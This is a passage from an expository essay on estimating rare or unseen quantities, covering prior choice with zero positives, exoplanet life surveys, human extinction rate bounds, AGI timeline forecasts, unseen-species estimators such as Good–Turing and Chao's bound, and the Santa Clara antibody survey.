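The flat prior gives an estimate about twice that of the Jeffreys prior, and this ratio doesn't shrink as the trial grows. After 20,000 patients, the means are 1/20,002 and 0.5/20,001. The numerators come entirely from the priors because the trial has no positives. The choice of prior hardly mattered with 200 comets among 300 interstellar objects, because the 200 observed positives far outnumbered the one or half a positive added by the prior. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, found that the choice of prior still affects the estimate in very large samples, even when there are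 one or two positives.

The choice of prior can matter to a patient, because it can roughly double the estimated chance of illness. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. About one newborn in 250,000 had the disorder, and the test detected 99.9% of cases. The probability that Casey was ill depended on the rate of false positives, and the programme had no known false positives so far. If the true rate were zero, she would certainly have the disorder. A flat prior on the rate gives a 4.9% chance that she had it, and a Jeffreys prior gives 9.4%.

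The rule of three would have given Casey a chance of less than 2%. Using a high limit for the false-positive rate makes a positive result look more like a false alarm, so it is not necessarily cautious. Winkler and colleagues therefore advise against using worst-case values when the result could err in either direction. After consulting medical experts, they used a Beta(1, 999) prior for the false-positive rate, which gave Casey a chance of 5.3%.

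They also recommend an informative prior for the contrast agent. In their example, the expected risk before the trial is the old agent's 0.15%, and there is a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. The beta distribution that fits these two judgements is Beta(0.042, 27.96). After the 167 patients, the expected risk falls to 0.022%, about a seventh of what it was.

That is a large drop for a result that had a 78% chance of happening if nothing had improved. It comes from the shape of the prior, Beta(0.042, 27.96), which puts half its weight on risks below about one in 700 million. Few doctors would believe that of an injected drug. Beta(1, 666) has the same mean, but the same trial lowers its expected risk only to 0.12%. So two sensible judgements about a risk may not be enough when there are no positives, because the estimate also depends on the prior's shape near zero.

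### Planet surveys that find no life

Astronomers are planning telescopes that could examine the atmospheres of a few dozen rocky planets with mild temperatures. In *What if we find nothing?*, Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025) calculated what we would learn if such a survey found no sign of life. They used five priors for the share of planets with life, considered surveys of up to 100 planets, and assumed at first that every observation was correct.

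Three of the priors are the flat prior, the Jeffreys prior and Kerman's Beta(⅓, ⅓). The other two represent an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist starts with a flat prior and counts Earth as a planet with life and Mars and Venus as planets without it, which gives Beta(2, 3). Angerhausen and colleagues admit that this involves a selection effect, because we could not have found ourselves on a lifeless planet. The pessimist uses Beta(0.005, 0.005), a proper distribution close to the Haldane prior.

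The table shows the posterior means after 20 planets and the 99.9% upper limits after 40 and 80.

| Prior | Best estimate after 20 planets | 99.9% limit after 40 | 99.9% limit after 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist, Beta(2, 3) | 8.0% | 19% | 10% |
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 4.5% | 16% | 8% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 2.4% | 13% | 7% |
| Kerman, Beta(⅓, ⅓) | 1.6% | 11% | 6% |
| Pessimist, Beta(0.005, 0.005) | 0.025% | 3% | 1% |

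After about 20 planets, four of the five priors give a best estimate below roughly 5%. Angerhausen and colleagues report that all five do, but the optimist's estimate is 2/25, or 8%, and does not fall below 5% until the 36th planet.

They also conclude that it takes about 40 planets to rule out a share above 20% with 99.9% confidence, and about 80 to rule out a share above 10%. We can check this with the rule of three, adjusted for 99.9% confidence. The natural log of 0.001 is −6.9, so the upper limit is about 7/n, which gives 17.5% for 40 planets and just under 9% for 80.

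So an empty survey would rule out mostly the same large shares under each prior, but estimates of how rare life is still depend heavily on the prior. After 20 planets, the flat prior's estimate is about 180 times the pessimist's, and after 80 planets it is almost 200 times. Someone deciding whether to build a telescope for 100 more planets or for 10,000 would reach very different conclusions from the two estimates.

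The planned missions may also be too small for the stricter limits. A basic version of the Large Interferometer for Exoplanets, a proposed European-led space telescope, would find about six planets similar to Earth in size and temperature. If all six were lifeless, the 99.9% limit under the Jeffreys prior would be 57%. A larger version would find about 16, for a limit of 28%, and NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory would reach about 23% with 20. The larger interferometer could reach 13% only with a broader definition of a suitable planet, which raises the expected number to 38.

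### Planets that astronomers misread

Real observations will be less certain. Angerhausen and colleagues consider what happens if astronomers are only 80% sure of each negative result. In their worst case, one in five of the planets that look lifeless has life. Each planet then adds 0.2 to the count of positives and 0.8 to the count of negatives, so after N planets the Jeffreys prior becomes Beta(½+0.2N, ½+0.8N). Its mean stays above 20% however many planets the astronomers observe.

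In the model, misreading 5% of the planets in a survey weakens the upper limit more than having half of them be the wrong kind. If half the planets turn out not to be rocky, for example, astronomers can make up for it by observing twice as many.

However, the 20% floor depends on how we interpret "80% sure". In the worst case, a fifth of all the apparently lifeless planets have life, so the estimate can't go below a fifth. If the telescope instead misses life on a fifth of the planets that *have* it, a randomly chosen planet looks lifeless with probability 1−0.8p, and the 95% limit becomes 3/(0.8n). For 100 planets this is 3.75% instead of 3%, and the limit keeps falling as the survey grows.

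The floor is a real problem if astronomers learn from another source that a fixed share of their negatives are wrong, but imperfect telescopes do not generally cause it. To calculate the limit, astronomers still need to know how often the telescope misses life, which is hard to measure before anyone has found any.

One way around this is to ask a narrower question, such as how many planets have both methane and oxygen above certain levels, which can be answered more reliably with a telescope. Angerhausen and colleagues concede that the answer would be less useful, since life elsewhere may not produce those gases.

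### Is the flat prior optimistic?

Angerhausen and colleagues call the flat prior "rather optimistic" about life because it gives so much weight to the possibility that a large share of planets have it. Life could easily exist on fewer than one planet in a million, but the flat prior assigns almost no probability to that. They consider the Jeffreys and Kerman priors more neutral.

Kerman designed his prior so that the true share is about equally likely to be above or below the observed share. As he points out, this doesn't work when there are no positives, because the observed share is then zero and the true share can't be below it.

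Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008), in *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*, defend the flat prior for data with no events. Their criticism, as Kerman summarises it, is that priors with a or b below 1 have too much influence on the posterior. With no positives, the posterior density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b+n−1), which becomes infinite at p = 0 if a is less than 1. The prior already has this spike, and a survey with no positives can never be evidence against it. Under the flat prior, the posterior is the likelihood rescaled to integrate to 1.

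If none of 20 patients has a side effect, the Jeffreys prior gives a 5% chance that the risk is below one in 10,000, while the flat prior gives 0.2%. A sample of 20 is too small to distinguish a risk of one in 10,000 from one in 1,000, so this difference comes from the priors.

The flat prior also fits the rule of three, since its 95% limit is about 3/(n+1). The Jeffreys limit is about 1.9/n. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) found that, among the common default priors, only the flat prior and one due to the economist Arnold Zellner agree with the rule. After 20 patients without the side effect, the Jeffreys prior gives a 95% probability that the risk is below 9%. Yet if the risk were exactly 9%, 20 patients would all escape the side effect about 15% of the time.

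The 2009 paper also corrects a common mistake. If none of n patients had a side effect and n is large, the 95% upper limit for the number of cases among the next n patients is four, not three as people sometimes assume. Under the flat prior, the chance of at least one case is 1/2, the chance of at least two is 1/4, and so on, halving each time. The chance of no more than three cases is therefore 15/16, or 93.75%, which is just short of 95%.

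These are good reasons for a drug regulator to use the flat prior, because understating a danger is usually worse than overstating it. But a prior that agrees with a cautious classical limit may still describe our knowledge poorly. The flat prior tends to overestimate, which people call cautious when it makes a drug look dangerous and optimistic when it makes the Galaxy look full of life.

The Jeffreys prior doesn't describe drug risks realistically either, because, as Winkler and colleagues point out, every symmetric prior gives a 50% chance that more than half of all patients will have the side effect. Records of earlier side effects could supply a better prior for drugs, but astronomers have no such records for life.

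### When the trial is a stretch of time

Years without a disaster resemble patients without a side effect, but time doesn't divide naturally into separate units as a group of patients does, so someone has to decide how long a period counts as one trial.

Under Laplace's rule, the probability that the first n trials all fail is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n+1) = 1/(n+1).

Suppose we have no data and want the chance that an event will happen for the first time within ten years. The chance is 1/2 if the whole decade counts as one trial, 10/11 (91%) if each year does, and 120/121 (99%) if each month does.

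The answers differ because the flat prior gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, whether a trial lasts a month or a year. But a 50% chance every month implies a 99.98% chance of at least one success in a year, not 50%. This is the same problem as the cube factory, with time in place of size.

When the record is long, the choice of trial length makes little difference. After N failures, the probability that the next m trials will all fail is (N+1)/(N+m+1). If nothing has happened for 100 years, the chance of an event in the next ten is 10/111 with yearly trials and 120/1321 with monthly trials, both about 9%. As the trials get shorter, the chance approaches t/(T+t), where T is the length of the record and t is the length of the period ahead. With no record, T is zero and the formula gives a probability of 1.

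We can avoid trials by assuming the event has a constant rate λ, so that the probability of T quiet years is e^(−λT), but the answer still depends on the prior. A flat prior on λ gives a probability of t/(T+t), or 9.1% here, for an event in the next t years. The Jeffreys prior, proportional to 1/√λ, gives 1−√(T/(T+t)), or 4.7%. The log-uniform prior, which is supposed to suit a rate when we don't know the time scale, gives no answer without a lower limit on λ. Its posterior density is proportional to e^(−λT)/λ, which has infinite weight near zero, as the Haldane posterior does.

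### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses our species' long survival to put an upper limit on the annual probability that natural causes will wipe out humanity. This limit covers hazards that nobody has identified, because any of them could have ended our species. Adding up the probabilities of known natural hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, would leave out the unidentified ones.

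Fossils from Ethiopia suggest that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the rate of natural extinction is μ per year, the probability of surviving that long is e^(−200,000μ). Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare this with the probability at a rate of one in 100 million per year, which makes survival almost certain. Survival is ten times less likely than that if μ is (ln 10)/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000, and they conclude that the true rate is "likely" lower. It is a million times less likely if μ is about 1 in 14,000, and they conclude that the true rate is "almost guaranteed" to be below this.

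These figures use no prior, so they don't directly give the probability that the rate is low. But adding a prior makes little difference to the conclusion. The chance that the rate is above 1 in 87,000 is 10% under a flat prior on μ and 3% under the Jeffreys prior. Someone would need a very strong prior belief in high rates to think that 1 in 14,000 was too low a limit. An estimate of the rate itself would depend much more on the prior, and the paper doesn't make such an estimate from the survival record.

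Longer records give lower limits. A possible early modern human from Morocco is about 315,000 years old, which would lower the first limit to 1 in 137,000. Starting with the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers it to 1 in 870,000. The last figure needs some caution, because several species of *Homo* have died out while the genus survived. It is also below the top of the typical range the paper cites for mammals, about 1 in 560,000 a year.

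All these limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. They do not cover the risk of nuclear war, and they could be too low for a natural disease that now spreads faster because people travel by air.

### Could a survivor's record be misleading?

Nobody could study humanity's record of survival if humanity had not survived. A species may also need a very long time to develop the science to date its own fossils. If so, every species that developed it would find a long record of survival, even if most species like it had died out early.

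To test for this bias, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled how long it takes a species to reach the point where it can study its own past. In their simplest model, the chance of reaching this point is the same each year. Suppose getting there takes a million years on average, while extinction typically comes after 1,000 years. Nearly all such species would die out first. The few that succeeded would do so within about 1,000 years on average, so they would find only a short record of their own survival. Our long record is therefore still evidence against rapid extinction.

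The bias in this model is small, even if science is extremely unlikely to develop. At most, it raises the limit of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

The bias can be much worse if science always takes a long time. If it takes exactly 195,000 years, everyone who studies the question will belong to a species that has survived at least that long, so only the last 5,000 years of our record count as evidence. Something similar happens if science requires many slow steps in a row. With 16 steps, we would expect to see a record of about 200,000 years even if the extinction rate were as high as 1 in 14,000 per year.

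Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject these models as overconfident. The version with 16 steps gives less than a 0.02% chance that science could develop within 100,000 years. They point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If some groups reached this stage more than 100,000 years before others, the timing can't have been fixed.

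This is reasonable evidence against a fixed schedule for art and tools, but science came much later and probably needed other steps too. The evidence from other species is more convincing, because our being here to study them depended less on their survival. Estimates of natural extinction rates for mammals are all well below 1 in 14,000 a year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

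Some natural disasters are more frequent. One estimate is that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen once every 17,000 years, but they don't necessarily threaten humanity. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived both before and after the largest eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago.

### Counting the years until artificial general intelligence

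In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson tried to repair Laplace's rule for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. AI research began in 1956, so with yearly trials there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule then gives a 16/81, or 20%, chance of AGI by the end of 2036. But it would also have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year, which Davidson considered far too high. He compared AGI with other ambitious technologies and chose a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, which turns the flat prior into Beta(1, 299) and lowers the forecast to 16/379, or 4%. The forecast also depended on what he counted as a trial. His central forecast was 8% when he counted researchers' work instead of years, and 15% when he counted growth in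 computing power. Combining these gave about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method on the forum LessWrong, objected that there is no clear first trial to assign a probability to.

Davidson made this forecast in 2021. The version with yearly trials changes only as years pass without AGI, because each one counts as another failure. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, that version gives a 10/379, or 2.6%, chance that it will arrive in the following ten years, slightly less than the 2.7% it gave for the ten years after 2020. Davidson deliberately left out evidence such as progress in what AI systems can do, and expected readers to adjust his forecast for it.

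## Species and words not yet seen

When no patient has had a side effect, the estimated risk depends heavily on the prior. A butterfly collection similarly has no data on species the collector hasn't caught yet, but it usually includes some species caught only once. If there are enough of those, we can estimate without a prior how many new species the collector will catch on the next trip.

### Corbet's butterflies

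In the early 1940s, the British naturalist Alexander Steven Corbet came home from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya and asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he would see if he went back for two more. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) retells the story. The question seemed impossible to answer because it was about species Corbet had never caught, and his table had no column for them.

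Corbet caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and 24 four times. *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals* (Fisher, Corbet and Williams, 1943) lists the counts up to 24 specimens, which cover 501 of his 620 species. Once Corbet had 24 specimens of a species, he no longer collected every one he saw, so the list leaves out the most common species.

Fisher noticed that the number of species with n specimens was close to αxⁿ/n, where x is slightly less than 1 and α is about 135 for Malaya. This gives 135, 67, 45 and 33 species with one, two, three and four specimens. If a large collection follows this formula, doubling its size adds about α × ln 2 species, or about 94 for Malaya.

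To derive the formula, Fisher had to assume a distribution for how common the species are. Near zero, his distribution has the same shape as the log-uniform prior, so it implies an unlimited number of species too rare to catch. Fisher knew the real number was finite, but thought the formula was a good approximation when many species are rare.

In 1956, I. J. Good and George Toulmin found an estimate that does not need this assumption. It adds the number of species caught once, subtracts the number caught twice, adds the number caught three times, and so on. If we group the additions first and the subtractions second, the counts up to 15 specimens give

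(118 + 44 + 29 + 20 + 20 + 12 + 6 + 6) − (74 + 24 + 22 + 19 + 15 + 14 + 12) = 255 − 180 = 75

The 1943 paper has nine more counts, and the estimate is still 75 when they are included. Its standard deviation is about 25, the square root of the number of species, so Fisher's 94 is compatible with it.

To see why the signs alternate, suppose the traps catch an average of λ specimens of some species every two years, at random times. The probability of catching none in the first two years is e^(−λ), and the probability of catching at least one in the next two is 1−e^(−λ). The species is therefore a new discovery on the second trip with probability

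e^(−λ) × (1−e^(−λ)) = λe^(−λ) − λ²e^(−λ)/2! + λ³e^(−λ)/3! − …

The first term on the right is the probability of catching the species exactly once on the first trip, the second is the probability of catching it exactly twice, and so on. If we add this up over all species, the left side becomes the expected number of new species, and the right side becomes the expected number caught once, minus the expected number caught twice, plus the expected number caught three times, and so on. We don't know these expected numbers, but Corbet's table gives the observed ones.

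This assumes that the second trip resembles the first and that specimens arrive independently. The second assumption is doubtful, because butterflies of the same species tend to gather in the same places. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) proves that the estimate still works even if only the days are independent of each other, provided that the number of species found in one day is limited. Without a limit, all the remaining species could live in a single cave that the first expedition missed.

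### The chance that the next one is new

*The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953) gives the chance that the next specimen belongs to a new species as about n₁/N, where n₁ is the number of species seen once and N is the number of specimens. Alan Turing had suggested the idea to Good, who gave him much of the credit, and statisticians now call n₁/N the Good–Turing estimate.

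If N+1 specimens are in random order, the last one belongs to a new species exactly when it is the only specimen of its species in the set. Each specimen is equally likely to come last, so the chance of this is the expected number of species with exactly one specimen in the set, divided by N+1.

We can check this with algebra. If a species makes up a share p of the population, the chance of missing it in N specimens and then finding it in the next is p(1−p)ᴺ. The chance of finding it exactly once in N+1 specimens is (N+1)p(1−p)ᴺ, which is N+1 times as large. This ratio is the same for every p, so it also holds for the sum over all species, however many there are and however common each one is. The estimate therefore needs no prior over the number of species. Its only approximation is using the observed n₁/N in place of the expected number of species found exactly once in N+1 specimens, divided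 by N+1.

The same method works for words. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Efron and Thisted, 1976) estimates how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. His known works are 884,647 words long and contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear only once. Dividing 14,376 by 884,647 gives a 1.6% chance that the next word in a newly discovered play would be one he had not used before.

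To use an extension of Laplace's rule that Harold Jeffreys studied, we would first need to know the size of Shakespeare's vocabulary. The method adds one imaginary appearance to each of the s possible words, so a word that appears r times has an estimated share of (r+1)/(N+s). The estimated chance that the next word is new is 4% if Shakespeare knew 70,000 words and 51% if he knew a million. As Good points out, the method ignores the information in the full set of counts. If half of Shakespeare's next words were going to be new, words he used only once would make up far more than 1.6% of his existing works.

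The Good–Turing estimate is accurate on average over many samples, but it isn't a posterior probability. It can be absurd when n₁ is small. After 'Oumuamua, astronomers had seen one interstellar object, so the estimate gave a 100% chance that the next would be a new kind. For the bag with 99 red balls drawn, it gives a 0% chance that the last ball is another colour, because no colour has appeared exactly once. Good recommended the method only when n₁ is reasonably large, and suggested smoothing the counts before using them.

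### Another complete works of Shakespeare

Shakespeare used 14,376 words once in his known works, 4,343 twice, 2,292 three times and 1,463 four times. If someone discovered an equal amount of new Shakespeare, continuing the alternating sum through all the counts gives an estimate of 11,430 new words, with a standard deviation of 178. A version of Fisher's model gives 11,483. These figures count every different string of letters separately, so "girl" and "girls" are two words. The new writing would also have to be similar to the old. Efron and Thisted would not expect the estimate to work if the new writing consisted entirely of business letters.

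They also calculated what the counts imply about larger discoveries. A computer searched for the mixes of common and rare words that would produce the fewest and the most new words while still matching the observed counts to within about one standard deviation.

| Amount of new text, compared with the known works | Fewest new words | Most new words |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 11,205 | 11,732 |
| 3 times | 23,828 | 29,411 |
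| 5 times | 29,898 | 45,865 |
| 10 times | 34,640 | 86,600 |
| 20 times | 35,530 | 167,454 |
| Unlimited | 35,554 | No limit |

The range is narrow for an equal amount of text, but for ten times as much text, the upper figure is two and a half times the lower one. Efron and Thisted conclude that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words he never used, for a total vocabulary of at least 66,500. If we allow the counts to differ by two standard deviations instead of one, the minimum number of unused words falls to about 31,000.

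### Predicting beyond a doubling

If the second trip is t times as long as the first, the Good–Toulmin estimate becomes

n₁t − n₂t² + n₃t³ − …

where n₂ is the number of species caught twice, and so on. When t is at most 1, so that the second trip at most doubles the total sample, the powers of t keep the later terms under control. When t is above 1, they grow rapidly. For a second trip twice as long as Corbet's first, the running total goes 236, −60, 292, −92, 836. After all 24 counts, it reaches about −29 million new species.

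Stopping the sum early doesn't solve the problem, because the answer then depends on where we stop. But the estimates tend to alternate between too high and too low, so averaging over many stopping points cancels much of the error. Efron and Thisted used an average of this kind. Orlitsky and colleagues later proved that, with a sample of n observations, such averages can predict the results of a further sample up to roughly log n times as large, and that no method can do much better for every possible population.

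How far ahead the method can predict grows slowly with sample size, since squaring the sample size only doubles that range. The guarantee can also allow errors that are large compared with the estimate, because it measures them against the largest possible number of new species, which is one per new observation. For a second complete works of Shakespeare, an error of 1% on this scale would be about 8,800 words, while the estimate is only 11,430 new words.

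We can predict further ahead if we add an assumption. Eriksson follows earlier researchers in assuming a power law for the rare species, so the number of species found grows as a power of the sample size. He estimates the exponent by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the total number seen. For Shakespeare this ratio is 0.46, which gives about 11,700 new words for an equal amount of new text and 62,600 for ten times as much. The second figure is plausible, but the table shows that anything from 35,000 to 87,000 would fit the counts about as well.

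A good fit doesn't justify the assumption either. Efron and Thisted noted that Fisher's model matched Shakespeare's word counts extremely well but must ultimately fail, because it implied that Shakespeare knew infinitely many words.

### A minimum but no maximum

Eriksson distinguishes between how much we will discover and how much we could discover. For example, a software company can estimate how many bugs its users will find in the next year much more easily than it can estimate how many bugs exist.

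Suppose Shakespeare knew a million extra words, each so rare that he would use it on average once in a million bodies of work the size of his own. Efron and Thisted point out that we would expect to see only one of them in the works we have. The word counts would look almost the same with or without the other 999,999, so they can't put an upper limit on his vocabulary. A survey with no positives, by contrast, puts an upper limit on prevalence but no lower limit above zero.

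The best-known minimum comes from the Taiwanese statistician Anne Chao, who published it in 1984. Let λ again be the average number of times we see a species in one sample. The expected number of species seen zero times is the sum of e^(−λ) over all species. The expected number seen once is the sum of λe^(−λ), and the expected number seen twice is the sum of λ²e^(−λ)/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products, the square of the number seen once can't exceed twice the number seen zero times multiplied by the number seen twice. Rearranging and using the observed counts gives

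number of unseen species ≥ n₁²/(2n₂).

The two sides are equal if all species are equally common. If some are much rarer than others, the true number is higher than the formula's result. For Shakespeare, the formula gives at least 23,800 unused words. This is lower than Efron and Thisted's 35,000 because the formula uses only two of the counts. *Improved nonparametric lower bound of species richness* argues that an accurate minimum is more useful in practice than an inaccurate estimate of the total.

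### How many species live on Earth?

Published estimates of the number of species on Earth range from 2 million to a trillion, according to *Estimating global bee species richness and taxonomic gaps* (2026). The lowest estimate is too low, because taxonomists have already described about 2.2 million.

Mora, Tittensor and colleagues (2011), in *How Many Species Are There on Earth and in the Ocean?*, estimated that there are 8.7 million species, with a standard error of 1.3 million, excluding bacteria and other microbes without a cell nucleus. Biologists group species into genera, genera into families, and so on up to phyla, and have discovered most of the larger groups. The number of groups rises regularly from phyla down to genera, and Mora and colleagues assumed that this pattern continues down to species.

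The method gave roughly the right totals for 18 relatively well-known groups, though most of the totals used for comparison were expert approximations. It did badly for bacteria, where biologists are still finding new groups at every level. It predicted about 10,000 species, which Mora and colleagues described as a minimum. *A census-based estimate of Earth's bacterial and archaeal diversity* (Louca, Mazel and colleagues, 2019) notes that one genetic database already contained hundreds of thousands of kinds.

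Recent estimates for animals disagree too. *Species Richness and Speciation Rates for all Terrestrial Animals* (2025) estimates that there are 1 to 3 million species of land animals. It calculates how quickly new species of mammals and birds arise, then assumes that cold-blooded animals of the same size and diet produce new species at the same rates. Colwell, Guzman and colleagues estimate that there are at least 14 to 20 million species of insects alone in *Constructing a lower-bound estimate of the global number of insect species* (2026).

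The insect estimate starts with 1.6 million insects caught in 15 traps in Costa Rica. DNA tests sorted them into 53,945 species, including 388 from one subfamily of parasitic wasps. Researchers had also collected wasps of this subfamily with other traps and by raising caterpillars, and one of Chao's methods put the minimum number of its species in the area at 2,394. The 15 traps caught about 16% of that number. If they caught the same share of all insect species, the area has about 333,000. The area has about 1,200 of the world's 73,000 tree species, and if it has the same share of the world's insect species, there are 20.3 million worldwide.

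Only the wasp figure is a minimum in Chao's sense. The other steps assume that two ratios are equal, and the result could be too high if they are not. The area might have 1,500 tree species instead of 1,200, for example, which would lower the total to 16.3 million. Ratios can also vary a lot between groups. Mora and colleagues cite a well-studied stretch of sea where scaling up from fish gave about 0.5 million marine species worldwide, while scaling up from crabs gave 1.5 million.

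Colwell and colleagues offer evidence for their ratios. Canada has about 400 insect species per tree species, California about 270, and the Costa Rican area 277. The traps also missed insects that live in the treetops, so the estimate is more likely to be too low. The 2025 estimate has weaker support for applying the rates of mammals and birds to insects.

### A million microbes or a trillion?

In 2016, the ecologists Kenneth Locey and Jay Lennon estimated that Earth has about a trillion species of microbes. Their estimate combines a model of biodiversity with regular relationships between the number of individuals in a sample and the number of species, according to *More support for Earth's massive microbiome*, a later defence of the estimate. The main assumption is that these relationships hold for the whole planet, which has vastly more microbes than any sample.

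Louca and colleagues instead estimated 0.8 to 1.6 million kinds of bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. They combined 1.7 billion genetic sequences from 492 studies and counted sequences as the same kind if they were at least 97% similar. This gave 739,880 kinds, and they used several methods to estimate how many were missing. Their list also included 92% of the sequences from another large survey. This is good evidence that they found most of the kinds such surveys can detect, but another survey could easily miss the same very rare kinds.

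The Good–Turing estimate gives at least a 99.98% chance that a randomly chosen cell belongs to a kind already on the list. Louca and colleagues warn against reading this as the share of *kinds* on the list. Earth has very roughly 10³⁰ microbial cells, so unlisted kinds could account for as many as 2 × 10²⁶ of them, enough for a trillion more kinds with 200 trillion cells each.

To rule this out, Louca and colleagues have to assume something about the rarest kinds. They fitted a bell-shaped curve to the abundances on a logarithmic scale, and the curve falls quickly for kinds rarer than those they found. *More support for Earth's massive microbiome* replies that Louca and colleagues' own data follow the relationships behind the trillion estimate. Both sides can therefore fit the same data, but they disagree about kinds too rare to appear in it.

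Evolutionary models haven't settled the question. Fishman and Lennon (2023), in *Macroevolutionary constraints on global microbial diversity*, showed that more than a trillion species could have evolved if species arose and died out at constant rates. This answers the objection that there hasn't been enough time for so many to evolve, but it is only weak evidence that they exist. Blakemore (2025), in *Biodiversity restated*, gives a much higher estimate of about 2 × 10²⁴ kinds in soil alone.

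### When the rarest kinds are mistakes

Kinds seen once are the most useful for estimating what is missing, but they are also the most likely to be errors. A misprint in an edition of Shakespeare can produce a false word that appears once, and a mistake in reading DNA can produce a false species. To avoid such errors, Louca and colleagues kept only kinds that appeared in at least two samples of the same study, although they acknowledge that some of the kinds they discarded may have been real.

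Wiens (2023), in *How many species are there on Earth?*, describes a study of fungi in which researchers found 1.1 million likely species and estimated that there are 6.3 million worldwide. Both figures exclude 9.5 million possible species that each appeared as a single sequence. If just one in ten of those were real, the number of species found would nearly double.

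## The Santa Clara antibody survey of 2020

Errors can also look like discoveries in medical surveys. When a disease is rare, even a low rate of false positives can account for most or all of the positive tests. In April 2020 this problem led to a public dispute over a survey by Bendavid and colleagues at Stanford University. They had tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, which are a sign of past infection.

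### From 50 positive tests to 81,000 infections

Fifty people tested positive, or 1.5%. Tests for the virus itself were scarce, so the county's official count of fewer than 1,000 cases was clearly too low, but nobody knew by how much. The team's first report estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had caught the virus. That meant 48,000 to 81,000 people, or 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases, as Andrew Gelman recounts in his *Chance* magazine column, *Assessing Evidence vs. Truth in the Coronavirus Pandemic*.

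The estimate also implied a death rate of 0.12% to 0.2% among infected people, much lower than the 0.5% to 1% estimated in places with outbreaks (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020, *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*).

The increase from 1.5% to at least 2.5% came from weighting. The team gave more weight to participants from underrepresented groups so that the sample would match the county by sex, ethnicity and zip code. The county has 58 zip codes and only 50 people tested positive, so one positive test in a zip code with few participants could noticeably raise the estimate. Weighting also magnifies false positives as much as true ones.

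It can't correct for people's reasons for taking part, either. The team recruited through Facebook ads, and the Petrie-Flom Center (2020) at Harvard pointed out that people who suspected they had been ill but couldn't get a test were probably more likely to volunteer. If people who had caught the virus were twice as likely to take part, their share of the sample would be about twice their share of the county, however accurate the test was.

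### Correcting for errors in the test

The sensitivity of a test is the share of infected people who test positive. Its specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative, so the false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. In a survey,

positive rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

The first product is the true positives and the second is the false ones. Solving for the prevalence gives

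prevalence = (positive rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the positive rate is 1.5% and the sensitivity is 80%. With a specificity of 99.5%, the prevalence is 0.010/0.795, or about 1.3%. With a specificity of 98.5%, the numerator is zero, so the prevalence is also zero. At any lower specificity, the formula gives a negative prevalence, which is meaningless.

Sensitivity matters much less. If the specificity is 99.5%, raising the sensitivity from 70% to 90% lowers the estimated prevalence only from 1.4% to 1.1%. Almost everyone in the survey was uninfected, so the false-positive rate applied to about 3,300 people, while the sensitivity applied to perhaps 40.

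Gelman told The Stanford Daily that a false-positive rate of 1.5% would produce about 50 positive tests by chance alone. He added that the true prevalence was obviously not zero but that the data were consistent with zero.

### Two false positives in 401

Laboratories measure the test's specificity on blood from people known to be uninfected. This counts false positives from any cause, including those nobody has imagined. In the first report, 399 of 401 such samples correctly tested negative. For sensitivity, 103 of 122 samples from infected people tested positive.

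Two errors in 401 is a false-positive rate of 0.5%, but the true rate could easily be higher. If it were 1.5%, there would still be a 6% chance of seeing two errors or fewer. A standard 95% confidence interval for the specificity runs from 98.2% to 99.9%. Among 3,330 uninfected people, that range means about 2 to 60 false positives.

Gelman and Carpenter combined these uncertainties in one model. It has three unknown quantities (the prevalence, the specificity and the sensitivity) and three binomial likelihoods, one for each set of counts:

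- 50 positives among 3,330 participants, with the positive rate given by the formula above
- 399 negatives among 401 uninfected samples
- 103 positives among 122 infected samples

With a flat prior on each unknown, the 95% posterior interval for the prevalence was 0% to 1.8%. Gelman and Vehtari (2022) reran the model in *Building up to a hierarchical model* and got 0.11% to 1.86%. Both intervals are entirely below the 2.5% to 4.2% in the first report, although neither includes that report's weighting.

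The flat prior on the specificity has some effect on this result. It adds one imaginary false positive, which raises the expected false positive rate from 2/401 to 3/403, or from about 17 to about 25 false positives among 3,330 uninfected people. The probability that Casey Smith was ill also depended on this choice of prior.

Any reasonable prior on the prevalence has little influence on the upper limit in this model, but the choice of prior matters more for values near zero than Gelman and Carpenter expected. Even the best-fitting prevalence, 1.2%, makes the data only about five times as probable as they would be if nobody had caught the virus and the false-positive rate were 1.4%. The data can't rule out zero, so a log-uniform prior on the prevalence would fail, just as the Haldane prior fails for a drug trial with no side effects. If errors could explain all 50 positive tests, the estimate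 can depend on the prior as much as it would with no positive tests.

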